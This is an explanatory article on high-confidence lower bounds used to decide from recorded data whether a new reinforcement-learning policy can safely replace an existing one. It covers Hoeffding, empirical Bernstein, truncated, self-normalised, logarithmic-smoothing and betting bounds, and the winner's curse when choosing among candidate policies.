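# High-confidence lower bounds for choosing a policy from a fixed batch of data

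## Replacing a working policy with only recorded data

A high-confidence lower bound is a number, computed from recorded data, that lies below a decision rule's true average performance with a chosen probability, often 95 per cent. Such bounds are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs make sequences of decisions and learn from the rewards that follow. They are needed when a hospital or website already has a working way of making some decision, has recorded its past decisions and their results, and is considering a new way. Trying the new way could cost money or hurt people, so the choice between the two must rest on the records alone.

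*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) introduces the problem with the example of a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors have an established treatment, but an analysis of past cases suggests a different one. Thomas defines the new treatment as safe to adopt only if the analysis guarantees, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the current one. The same reasoning applies when a mistake costs only money, as with a rule for choosing which advertisement to show, an example for which usable numbers are available.

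### An advertising rule and its records

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) trained a simulator of website visitors on data from a Fortune 50 company whose site receives hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each step, the state is a set of 31 numbers that summarize everything the site knows about the visitor. The action is the site's choice between two classes of advertisement. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The state then changes in response, and the next step begins. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Each run ends after 20 steps, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory.

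The return of a trajectory is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A visitor can click at most 20 times, so here the return is the number of clicks divided by 20. Many problems discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(t−1) for some γ between 0 and 1. The rescaling then subtracts the smallest possible total and divides by the difference between the largest and smallest possible totals.

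The value of a policy π, written V(π), is its expected return, or the average return over an unlimited number of runs. The policy that produced the advertising data earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory, and the policy proposed to replace it earned about 0.086. On the scale from 0 to 1, these are roughly 0.0038 and 0.0043. Thomas and his co-authors knew both values because they ran each policy a million times in a simulator, but a company with only its records would not know the proposed policy's value.

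The batch is the fixed set of n recorded trajectories. The behaviour policy produced the batch, the baseline policy is the one now in use, and a candidate policy is a new one under consideration. In the advertising case, the behaviour policy and the baseline are the same. They can differ, for instance when a firm's records date from a policy it has since dropped.

All of this assumes that future visitors will respond as past visitors did. Thomas gives the example of a bacterium that has become resistant to a drug since the hospital collected its data, which makes any bound computed from the old cases too optimistic about the drug. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) mentions that advertising firms commonly retrain their policies every day because visitors' habits drift. The guarantee holds exactly only if the environment does not change, and the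 user has to judge whether theirs is stable enough. An incomplete description of the visitor does less harm. Thomas derives his results for environments whose true state the decision-maker sees only in part, provided the policies use only recorded information.

### The safety criterion

Consider an algorithm that receives the batch D, a required level of performance V_min and an error probability δ. It returns either a policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the baseline stays in use. Write A(D) for whatever it returns. Thomas calls the algorithm safe if

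Pr( A(D) is a policy with V(A(D)) < V_min ) ≤ δ.

The user chooses V_min, usually the baseline's value, and δ, often 0.05. *Lecture 15* (Brunskill, 2019), a set of Stanford slides adapted from Thomas's, states the criterion in reverse, requiring the value of A(D) to be at least the behaviour policy's value with probability at least 1 − δ. The two versions agree when the behaviour policy is the baseline and keeping the baseline counts as returning it.

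The randomness in this criterion comes from the batch. If other people had visited the site that month, the company would have different records, and the same algorithm might have returned a different policy or none. Each policy's value is fixed, even if nobody knows it. So δ limits the probability of collecting a batch that leads the algorithm to return a bad policy, not the probability that a policy it has already returned is bad.

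Thomas reports that audiences often misunderstand what a confidence bound means, and he gives an example. An executive asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's value, and the researcher computes 0.8. The researcher may call 0.8 a 95% confidence lower bound, meaning that it came from a procedure whose result exceeds the true value on at most 5% of batches. It would be wrong to tell the executive that the value is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because both numbers are fixed and the value either is at least 0.8 or is not.

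A less familiar mistake is to conclude, when an algorithm that is safe at δ = 0.05 returns a policy, that one can be 95% confident the policy is good. Thomas shows that this does not follow. An algorithm that ignores its data, returns "No Solution Found" 95% of the time, and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy meets the safety criterion for any required level of performance. If that level is higher than the value of the best possible policy, the algorithm will return about 50 policies over 1,000 batches, all of them bad. Safety supports only a statement made before seeing the output: with 95% confidence, the algorithm will return either "No Solution Found" or a policy that reaches the required level. Thomas dropped his earlier name for the method, "high confidence policy improvement", because it wrongly implied that improvement was guaranteed.

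An algorithm that never changes the existing policy is also safe by this definition. Safety alone is therefore easy to achieve, so algorithms are better compared by how often they can return a good policy while still meeting the criterion.

Thomas and his co-authors also call a single policy safe when the data support a lower bound on its value at or above the required level. "Safe" here describes what the data support, while "good" and "bad" describe the policy's true value. In all these uses, "safe" refers to expected return, so a treatment rule with a better average can still do worse for some patients.

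### Where the problem came from

Methods for learning from a fixed batch predate such guarantees. Least-squares policy iteration (2001) and fitted Q-iteration (2005) both turn recorded data into a new policy, but neither bounds the probability that the new policy is worse than the old one. Conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford, 2002) does come with a guarantee of improvement, which is stronger in one respect because if the current policy is far enough from optimal, the method will, with high probability, change it for the better. However, it has to run the current policy to collect fresh data at every round. Thomas found that on a small gridworld, it needed more trajectories to make one change than his own methods needed to come close to the best policy. He notes that Kakade and Langford did not intend it as a practical safe algorithm.

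Mannor and colleagues in 2007 and Bottou and colleagues in 2013 attempted practical confidence bounds for untried policies, but when applied, both methods give only approximate bounds. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues introduced an exact bound, which they called "high confidence off-policy evaluation". Their second paper that year used it in an algorithm that also searches for the policy.

### Hoeffding's inequality

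Suppose for now that the policy being evaluated produced the data itself. Each of the n trajectories then gives one return, and the average of these returns estimates V(π). This estimate may be too high by chance, so a lower bound must subtract a margin large enough that the result exceeds V(π) with probability at most δ.

The simplest margin comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random quantities with a common mean μ, each lying between 0 and b, and let X̄ be their average. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

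μ ≥ X̄ − b·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This follows from the inequality in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, which limits the chance that a sum of such quantities exceeds its expected value by a given amount. For an average of n terms with range b, the chance of exceeding μ by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/b²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin.

Both conditions on the data matter. Because every return lies between 0 and b, including those not sampled, no single trajectory can move the average by more than b/n. Without a limit, one trajectory in 100,000 might have a return of −10,000. That would lower the policy's value by 0.1, but 99% of batches of 1,000 trajectories would not include such a trajectory, so their averages would not reflect the loss. Independence means that a high return on one trajectory does not make a high return on the next more likely. For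 the average to be far too high, many separate draws must be too high together, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as n grows. If a holiday lifted every visitor's mood at once, the errors would no longer cancel in this way, and n would overstate how much information the batch contains.

The margin depends on nothing else about the returns. *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994, a reprint of the original paper) makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so the margin holds for both clicks and blood-sugar readings. The result has also been hard to improve at that level of generality. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), no one improved the original inequalities until 1995.

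### Judging a policy on its own data

With returns between 0 and 1, b equals 1. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.122 for 100 trajectories and 0.012 for 10,000. A margin of 0.05 takes about 600. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Lowering the error probability δ widens the margin only slowly, because δ enters through a logarithm. At 100 trajectories, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.01 widens the margin from 0.122 to 0.152.

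The safety test compares the resulting bound with the required level. Suppose a policy's returns average 0.60 and the required level is 0.56. The bound is 0.478 with 100 trajectories and 0.55 with 600, so the policy fails in both cases. With 10,000 trajectories, the bound is 0.588 and the policy passes.

This test meets the safety criterion. Returning a policy is an error only if its true value is below the required level. Such a policy can pass only when the bound is above its true value, which Hoeffding's inequality limits to at most a fraction δ of batches. This argument holds only if the policy is fixed before anyone looks at the data used to test it. Trying many policies on the same trajectories and keeping whichever passes would invalidate it, so practical methods set some trajectories aside for the test.

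The required level may be uncertain too. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used an estimate of the baseline policy's performance. A stricter test is to apply the inequality in the other direction to get an upper bound on the baseline's value, then require the new policy's lower bound to reach it, with each bound allowed a failure probability of δ/2. With 10,000 trajectories from the baseline, that upper bound is 0.014 above the baseline's average.

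To pass the test reliably, a policy needs a true advantage larger than the margin. A policy whose true advantage equals the margin will pass only about half the time, because its estimated average return is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. A policy that is truly better by 0.05 will pass on at least 95% of batches if the margin is 0.025, which requires about 2,400 trajectories.

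The advertising policies show how much data this can take when the stakes per trajectory are small. Their values differ by less than 0.0005 on the scale from 0 to 1. Shrinking Hoeffding's margin to that gap takes about 6.6 million trajectories, even when the new policy generates the data itself. The inequality has to allow for visitors who click 20 times, although hardly anyone clicks at all. Thomas points out that it uses only the mean of the sample, so returns that are nearly all zero get the same margin as returns split evenly between zeros and ones.

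### When another policy produced the data

A company deciding whether to deploy a candidate policy has only trajectories from the behaviour policy. The average return in the batch therefore estimates the behaviour policy's value, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to those returns gives a valid lower bound on that value rather than on the candidate's. Collecting trajectories from the candidate would require deploying it, which is what the company is trying to decide.

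The standard remedy multiplies each recorded return by an importance weight, which is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The reweighted returns then average to the candidate's value, as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might. However, they no longer lie between 0 and 1, and they vary enormously. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) says that meaningful bounds can require a prohibitive amount of data, and it rules out the leading method of the time for fields such as robotics where data are scarce.

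Thomas and colleagues measured the effect on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They had 100,000 trajectories from one policy and wanted a 95% lower bound on the value of another, the candidate. The reweighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest possible one was over a billion, and that maximum replaces b in the margin. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, although the value cannot be less than 0. If the candidate had produced the same number of trajectories itself, the margin would have been 0.004.

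## Lower bounds from reweighted trajectories

The reweighted returns in the mountain-car example averaged 0.191, a plausible estimate of the candidate's value. The lower bound was absurd only because of the margin subtracted from that average. Researchers have therefore kept the reweighting and looked for margins that do not grow with the largest possible reweighted return.

### Why reweighting gives the right average

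A trajectory τ starts in a state s₁ that the environment supplies. The policy picks an action, a reward and a new state follow, and the cycle repeats for T steps. The probability of the whole trajectory under a policy π is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

Pr(τ | π) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · p(r₂, s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The factors written p describe the environment and are the same whichever policy is acting. Let π be the candidate and π_b the behaviour policy. In the ratio of the trajectory's two probabilities every p cancels, which leaves the importance weight:

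w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ).

A company can therefore compute the weight without knowing how visitors respond to advertisements. It needs only the probability that each policy gives to each recorded action. Other methods exist for when the old policy's probabilities are unknown. For example, *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) constructs confidence intervals from data collected under unknown behaviour policies.

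The importance-weighted return is X = w(τ)·R(τ), where R(τ) is the ordinary return. Its average over trajectories from the behaviour policy is

E[X] = Σ Pr(τ | π_b) · [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | π_b)] · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · R(τ) = V(π).

A trajectory that the candidate would produce three times as often as the behaviour policy gets a weight of 3, and one that it would produce half as often gets a weight of 1/2. Setting R(τ) to 1 shows that the weights average 1.

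The first sum covers only trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce. If the candidate can produce others, their returns are missing from the average. Because no return is negative, leaving them out can't raise E[X] above V(π), so Thomas and colleagues could prove that a lower bound on E[X] is also a lower bound on V(π). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if rewards can be negative, the analyst has to shift and rescale the returns first, using a known lowest value, and then convert the bound back.

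### One decision and a rare action

Suppose a website makes a single decision for each visitor. Its behaviour policy takes action A 5% of the time, and the candidate always takes it. A record containing A gets the weight 1/0.05 = 20, and every other record gets 0. If A earns a reward of 1 from 60% of visitors and 0 from the rest, then X equals 20 on 3% of records and 0 on the others. Its average is 0.6, the candidate's value.

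The range b is now 20 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin is 20 times as wide, and the company needs 400 times as much data to get the same margin as before. A margin of 0.05 now requires about 240,000 records instead of 600.

About 12,000 of those records would contain action A, although 600 trials of A would be enough if the company could run them. Some of the extra records are unavoidable because only one record in 20 contains A. The rest are needed because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rarely X reaches 20.

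Most of the recent work on these bounds concerns contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision per case, made after seeing some facts about the case. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the range of the weights is even more misleading. A trial assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for the new treatment are 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000. A margin proportional to the range becomes 200 times wider because of a few patients who may not appear in the data.

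### Measuring the variance

An inequality that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, known as an empirical Bernstein bound, uses the variance of the sample. Let X̄ be the average of the n weighted returns and S² their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ X̄ − √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b still appears, but in a term that shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. The other term depends on how much the returns vary. In the one-decision example, S² is about 11.6, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 41,000 records, a sixth of what Hoeffding's bound requires. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the largest weight, while Bernstein-type bounds depend on the average squared weight and are typically sharper.

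In mountain car, Thomas and colleagues got a lower bound of −129,703 from Maurer and Pontil's inequality and −5,831,000 from Hoeffding's on the same trajectories, so the improvement was large but the bound was still useless. Both figures imply that the weighted returns had a range of about 1.5 billion, although the largest in the data was about 316. A ratio of only 2.9 at each of the 20 steps is enough to produce a weight of that size, which is why long trajectories are so hard to evaluate. Reducing the range term alone to 0.05 would require some 260 billion trajectories.

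### Cutting off the upper tail

T. W. Anderson proposed a bound in 1969 that does without b. It sorts the observed returns as z₁ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, sets z₀ = 0, and states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ zₙ − Σᵢ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · min{ 1, i/n + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) }, where i runs from 0 to n − 1.

This formula uses no number larger than the largest observed return. The square root is the amount by which the observed proportions might differ from the true ones. The bound is the average after replacing that share of the returns, starting from the largest, with zeros. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the share is 0.43%, or about 430 trajectories.

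For mountain car this gave 0.055. The drop from 0.191 means the 430 largest returns supplied about 70% of the total. Anderson's bound is thus usable on data with a long upper tail, but it does not exploit a small variance. In the one-decision example it needs about 295,000 records, more than Hoeffding's inequality needs. It also requires all returns to come from the same distribution, so it cannot be used on batches that pool data from several behaviour policies.

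Thomas and colleagues combined the two ideas. They chose a cut-off c and replaced every weighted return above c with c, so that Yᵢ = min{Xᵢ, c}. Then they applied Maurer and Pontil's inequality to the Yᵢ, whose range is only c:

V(π) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2S²_Y ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The bound stays valid because lowering some returns can only lower their average. The expected value of the truncated returns is therefore at most V(π), and any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on V(π). This downward bias would be a fault in an estimate, but it does not invalidate a lower bound. An upper bound on the truncated average may still lie below V(π), because truncation removes the part of each return above c.

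A high cut-off leaves the range term large, while a low one lowers the average too much. On the mountain-car data, the best c was about 100, which reduces the range term from about 130,000 to about 0.009. However, the proof requires c to be fixed before looking at the returns it applies to. Trying many cut-offs on the same data and keeping the highest bound would invalidate the guarantee, just as trying many policies would.

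Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one-twentieth of the trajectories to choose c. For each c, they used the mean and variance of this subset to predict the bound that the remaining trajectories would give. They kept the c with the best prediction and computed the actual bound on the remaining trajectories. An unlucky choice of c loosens the bound but never invalidates it. They admit that the scheme, including the one-twentieth, is ad hoc.

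The result for mountain car was 0.154, about four-fifths of the sample mean.

| Bound | What the margin depends on | 95% lower bound, mountain car | Records for a margin of 0.05, one-decision example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible return, divided by √n | −5,831,000 | 240,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Sample variance, and largest possible return divided by n | −129,703 | 41,000 |
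| Anderson | Sorted returns, up to the largest observed | 0.055 | 295,000 |
| Truncated | Variance of the truncated returns, and the cut-off divided by n | 0.154 | 43,000 |

The last column follows from the formulas, assuming the sample matches its expected proportions. It shows that truncation helps when the range of possible returns is enormous and those near the top are too rare to matter, but not when the largest possible return is modest and occurs regularly.

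### The advertising test

The same paper tested the truncated bound on the simulated website, where the behaviour policy earns 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the candidate earns 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the behaviour policy, the 95% lower bound on the candidate's value was 0.077, just above the behaviour policy's value, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 at any batch size tested, up to about 20 million trajectories.

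Two million is a large batch by most standards, but Hoeffding's inequality would need 6.6 million even with data from the candidate policy itself. The difference comes from the sample variance, which is small because nearly all the returns are zero.

Although the candidate policy passed the safety test, Thomas and colleagues said they collected the extra 3 million trajectories because a guaranteed gain of 0.0005 clicks per trajectory might not cover the cost of switching policies. They also used the formula to find the smallest δ at which the candidate would pass for a given required level of performance. From a plot of this δ against the required level, a manager can see how strong the evidence is for a small gain, a large gain or a limited loss.

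### Tighter intervals that are only approximate

In their second paper of 2015, Thomas and colleagues conceded that the truncated bound tends to be too cautious, because it has to hold for every possible distribution of returns. They offered two alternatives that assume more. The first is Student's t-test, which treats the average X̄ as normally distributed:

V(π) ≥ X̄ − t · S/√n,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.64 for large batches at δ = 0.05. In the one-decision example this needs about 12,600 records for a margin of 0.05, less than a third of the exact bounds' requirement. The central limit theorem justifies the assumption as n grows, but it does not say how large n must be for a given set of weighted returns.

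The second alternative is the bootstrap. The analyst draws n returns at random, with replacement, from the n recorded ones, takes their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of these means indicates how much X̄ would vary from batch to batch, and the simplest 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of them fall below. Thomas and colleagues used a refinement called BCa ("bias corrected and accelerated"), which adjusts that percentage for bias and skew. *Bootstrapping with Models* notes that the bootstrap works with any method that estimates a policy's value from old data, whereas each exact bound needs its own proof.

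Thomas and colleagues compared error rates by drawing samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which is skewed and whose mean they knew. They computed 95% lower bounds 100,000 times at each sample size. A 95% lower bound can exceed the true mean in up to 5% of trials, but the truncated bound never did. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones. BCa's error rate was close to 5% at every sample size.

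This supports the bootstrap, but less strongly than it may seem. Thomas and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because its upper tail resembles that of weighted returns. With the shape they used, the largest of 100,000 draws would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in mountain car was more than 1,600 times the mean.

The direction of the skew also affects how far an approximate lower bound can be trusted. If the rare values are very high, as with weighted returns that are never negative, a batch that misses them has a low average, so the bound is conservative. Some of the estimators described below can instead have rare values that are very low. A batch that misses those has too high an average and too little variance, so an approximate bound can be too high with probability far above δ.

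Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe were one false but reasonable assumption of this sort true. They defend relying on such an assumption by noting that medical researchers routinely use BCa, and by arguing that in a changing environment the assumption of stable conditions may be less accurate than the assumption of normality. This argument is reasonable for advertising but weaker where conditions are stable and batches are small, because the statistical approximation may then be the main source of error. More recent experiments support this concern. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bootstrapping from a learned model gave much shorter intervals than the alternatives when the policies differed, but with small samples and a severe mismatch between the policies, those intervals could contain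 the true value less often than claimed.

### Subtracting a prediction

Another way to narrow the margin is to make the weighted returns less variable before applying any inequality. Suppose the company has a function q(x, a) that predicts the reward of action a for a visitor x. The doubly robust estimator replaces wr, the weighted reward of a single decision, with

Σₐ π(a|x) q(x, a) + w · (r − q(x, a)).

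The first part is the candidate's predicted reward from this visitor. The second part corrects that prediction using the observed reward. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) shows why this leaves the average unchanged. The weighted prediction w·q(x, a) has the same mean as the first part, so the two cancel on average, however bad the predictor is. A good predictor makes r − q small, so the weight multiplies a small error instead of a whole reward. The predictor must be fitted on other data, since otherwise it could fit the noise in the records it is applied to.

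In the one-decision example, the ideal prediction for A is 0.6. Records without A then count as 0.6 instead of 0, and records with A count as 8.6 after a success and −11.4 after a failure. The variance falls from 11.6 to 4.8, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality requires about 20,000 records instead of 41,000. The number required by Hoeffding's inequality doesn't change, because the highest and lowest values are still 20 apart. The remaining variance comes from the visitors, and no predictor of average rewards can remove it.

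Negative values also invalidate the simple form of the truncation argument, which requires returns that are never negative. Reducing the variance does not help much while the range term dominates. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) reports a doubly robust lower bound on eight real data sets. It was vacuous on three of them, while a simpler bound that only damped the weights gave usable numbers on all eight.

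*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) covers whole trajectories. The estimator is still right on average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, with a range that depends on the rewards, the predictions and the weights. But the paper reports that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and it uses normal approximations in its experiments.

### Dividing by the total weight

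The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂ = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the one-decision example every weight is either 20 or 0, so V̂ is the success rate among the records that contain A. Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 1 gives a margin of 0.05 from 600 of those records. That means 12,000 records in all, a twentieth of the original requirement.

The calculation is this simple only because all the nonzero weights are equal. In general they differ, which makes the estimator biased. With a single record, for example, V̂ equals that record's reward whatever its weight. The bias shrinks as the batch grows, but a valid bound must account for it at every batch size.

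A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which estimates how many records from the candidate itself would be equally informative. It equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. But it is a random quantity and does not by itself give a bound. Kuzborskij and colleagues derived one, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x) for any chosen x of 2 or more:

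V(π) ≥ B · (V̂ − ε) − √( x / (2n) ).

Here ε reflects how much V̂ would change if the behaviour policy drew its actions again, one record at a time. B is a number between 0 and 1 that corrects for the bias and is close to 1 when the policies are similar. The last term accounts for the chance that the batch contains unusually favourable cases. The analyst estimates ε and B by simulating new actions from the behaviour policy, which takes considerable computing time. The proof also assumes that each case has exactly one right action, which earns a reward of 1, and that all other actions earn 0. This assumption fits tasks such as labelling images much better than medicine.

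They tested the bound on 10,000 simulated records with an effective sample size of 655. Over 100 repetitions, neither their bound nor any of three other exact bounds ever exceeded the true value, even when δ allowed frequent errors. All four were therefore looser than necessary, though theirs was considerably tighter than the others for δ up to 0.1. Empirical likelihood, an approximate method whose guarantee holds only as n grows without limit, gave lower bounds that were on average very close to the true value, but for small δ they exceeded it more often than δ allowed.

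### Logarithms instead of a cut-off

The truncated bound counts a return just below c in full and ignores everything above c. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) replaces this sharp cut-off with a gradual one, counting each weighted return X as ln(1 + λX)/λ for a chosen λ > 0. With λ = 0.01, a return of 1 counts as 0.995, a return of 316 as about 143, and a return of 1.5 billion as about 1,650.

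They reached their bound by a long route, through a family of bounds that use more and more moments of the returns, but a short argument also leads to it. The ratio (1 + λX)/(1 + λV(π)) is never negative and has an average of exactly 1. Multiplying the ratios for n independent records gives a product whose average is also 1, and a nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 can reach 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for V(π) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

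V(π) ≥ (1/λ) · { exp[ (1/n) Σ ln(1 + λXᵢ) − ln(1/δ)/n ] − 1 }.

This formula does not include a range or require a variance estimate. Sakhi and colleagues state and test it only for single decisions, but the argument for it requires only independence and nonnegative returns, so it also covers whole trajectories. It does not cover doubly robust estimates, which can be negative. With λ = 1/√n, the setting in their tests, the one-decision example needs about 28,000 records.

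One of their experiments used a standard classification data set as a decision problem, with a behaviour policy that favoured the wrong label for some classes. The table gives each bound as a percentage of the candidate's true value, so 0 is a useless bound and 100 a perfect one. The clipped-weights column uses an empirical Bernstein bound. Implicit exploration, a method from 2024, shrinks the weights by adding a constant to their denominators.

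| Records | Self-normalised | Clipped weights | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| 2,048 | 35.1 | 55.9 | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| 16,384 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 95.9 | 96.5 |

Lower bounds have become much tighter since the self-normalised bound of 2021, and on small batches the newer bounds give a usable number where that one does not. Most of this improvement had already come with the implicit exploration bound. Sakhi and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as the implicit exploration bound for every policy and every λ, but here the improvement is about one percentage point. They found the same ordering across about 500 combinations of data sets, policies and noise levels, but all of these were single-decision problems, so the results are not evidence about 20-step trajectories such as those in mountain car.

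### Bounds as bets

The product in that argument has a second interpretation. Karampatziakis and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a claim about the policy's value. Suppose the claim is that V(π) is no more than ν. Before each record, the sceptic stakes a fraction b of her current wealth, and the record then multiplies her wealth by

1 − b + b · X/ν.

If the claim is true, this factor averages at most 1, and the probability that the analyst's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If her wealth does reach 1/δ, she rejects ν as too low. The lower bound is the smallest ν she does not reject.

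Setting b = λν/(1 + λν) turns the factor into (1 + λX)/(1 + λν), so logarithmic smoothing is the special case in which the sceptic fixes λ in advance. Any rule for choosing stakes gives a valid bound if each stake depends only on earlier records, but a poor rule gives a loose bound. Her wealth grows slowly even against a false claim if the stakes are too small, and she loses nearly all of it on the many records with X = 0 if they are too large. The best λ depends on the average squared weighted reward, which nobody knows in advance.

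Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid choosing a single b by spreading the initial wealth over all possible values and keeping the total. They prove that the resulting bound approaches the true value at a rate set by the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, even if the weights have no upper limit. Many earlier bounds were proven valid, but without a proof of how quickly they tighten.

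Spreading the wealth across bets reduces the final total, since most of it goes to bad bets. The version that Ryu and colleagues used in their experiments ends with the wealth of the best fixed bet divided by about √(πn), where π is the constant 3.14. In the one-decision example, that raises the requirement to about 81,000 records, twice what Maurer and Pontil's inequality needs. The method makes more sense where the range is unknown or extremely large. Their experiments suggest a modest advantage. They used three bounds to choose among 48 trained policies on three data sets at three sample sizes, and theirs was the best or statistically tied with the best in all nine cases. The empirical Bernstein bound of 2009 was usually close behind.

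No single bound has replaced the others. *SNPL* (2025), a method for improving several objectives at once, uses an empirical Bernstein bound on weighted rewards and notes that it may be conservative in practice. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proposes replacing its empirical Bernstein bound with a betting bound, which it describes as often tighter for skewed data. The betting bound divides the wealth among a short list of bet sizes, which reduces the final wealth by at most a factor equal to the length of the list, compared with using only the best size on it. The 2026 economics survey still presents the truncated bound as the standard construction and mentions logarithmic smoothing as a later alternative.

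### Looking again after adding data

The probability that a sceptic's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, no matter how long she bets. Bounds built on this fact, unlike ordinary bounds, remain valid when the analyst checks them repeatedly. Karampatziakis and colleagues explain that when someone finds an ordinary interval inconclusive, collects more data and recomputes it, there is a second chance of error, so the stated error probability no longer applies.

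This happened in the advertising study, where Thomas and colleagues computed a bound at 2 million trajectories, another at 5 million, and a third after running the candidate for a further million. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one of the three fails could be as high as 15%. An analyst who plans three checks in advance can simply allow each a third of δ, which widens Hoeffding's margin by about 17%. If the number of checks isn't known in advance, a betting bound works better.

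Karampatziakis and colleagues use such bounds for what they call gated deployment. The old policy keeps running and collecting data, and the system updates the candidate's bounds with every new record. The candidate replaces the old policy as soon as the data rule out that the old policy is better, which may never happen.

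## Choosing among many policies and testing the choice

Checking many candidates once gives an analyst several chances to make an error, just as checking one candidate repeatedly does. Each bound described so far applies to one policy that the analyst fixed in advance. In practice, a company may compare 20 versions of an advertising rule, or let a program search millions of settings for the one that looks best on the recorded data.

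### The winner's curse

Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and all slightly below the required level. The company tests each on separate data at δ = 0.05. Each passes with probability at most 0.05, so the probability that all 20 fail is at least 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false pass is therefore up to 64%.

A company with one batch would test all 20 policies on the same trajectories, which makes their errors related. If the policies are nearly identical, they pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one error stays near 5%. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the only safe claim is that this chance is at most the sum of the separate chances. Thomas and colleagues note that a search over two policies can have an error rate of 2δ. For 20 policies at δ = 0.05, the sum is 100%, so the bound provides no guarantee.

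The policy with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) call this problem the winner's curse in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. It also arises in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. If 20 policies have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error), the highest estimate is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. An approximate 95% lower bound subtracts only 1.64 standard errors, so the bound for the policy with the highest estimate is on average above its true value.

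In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) simulated a treatment that was slightly harmful on average, so the baseline policy of treating nobody was the best available. Choosing the policy with the largest estimated gain replaced the baseline policy with a worse one in more than 80% of runs.

### Dividing the error probability

One fix is to divide δ among the candidates, just as an analyst can divide it among checks planned in advance. If each of N candidates gets δ/N, the union bound guarantees that the chance of any bound failing is at most δ, however the errors are related. All N bounds therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the company can choose any candidate for any reason and that candidate's bound is still valid.

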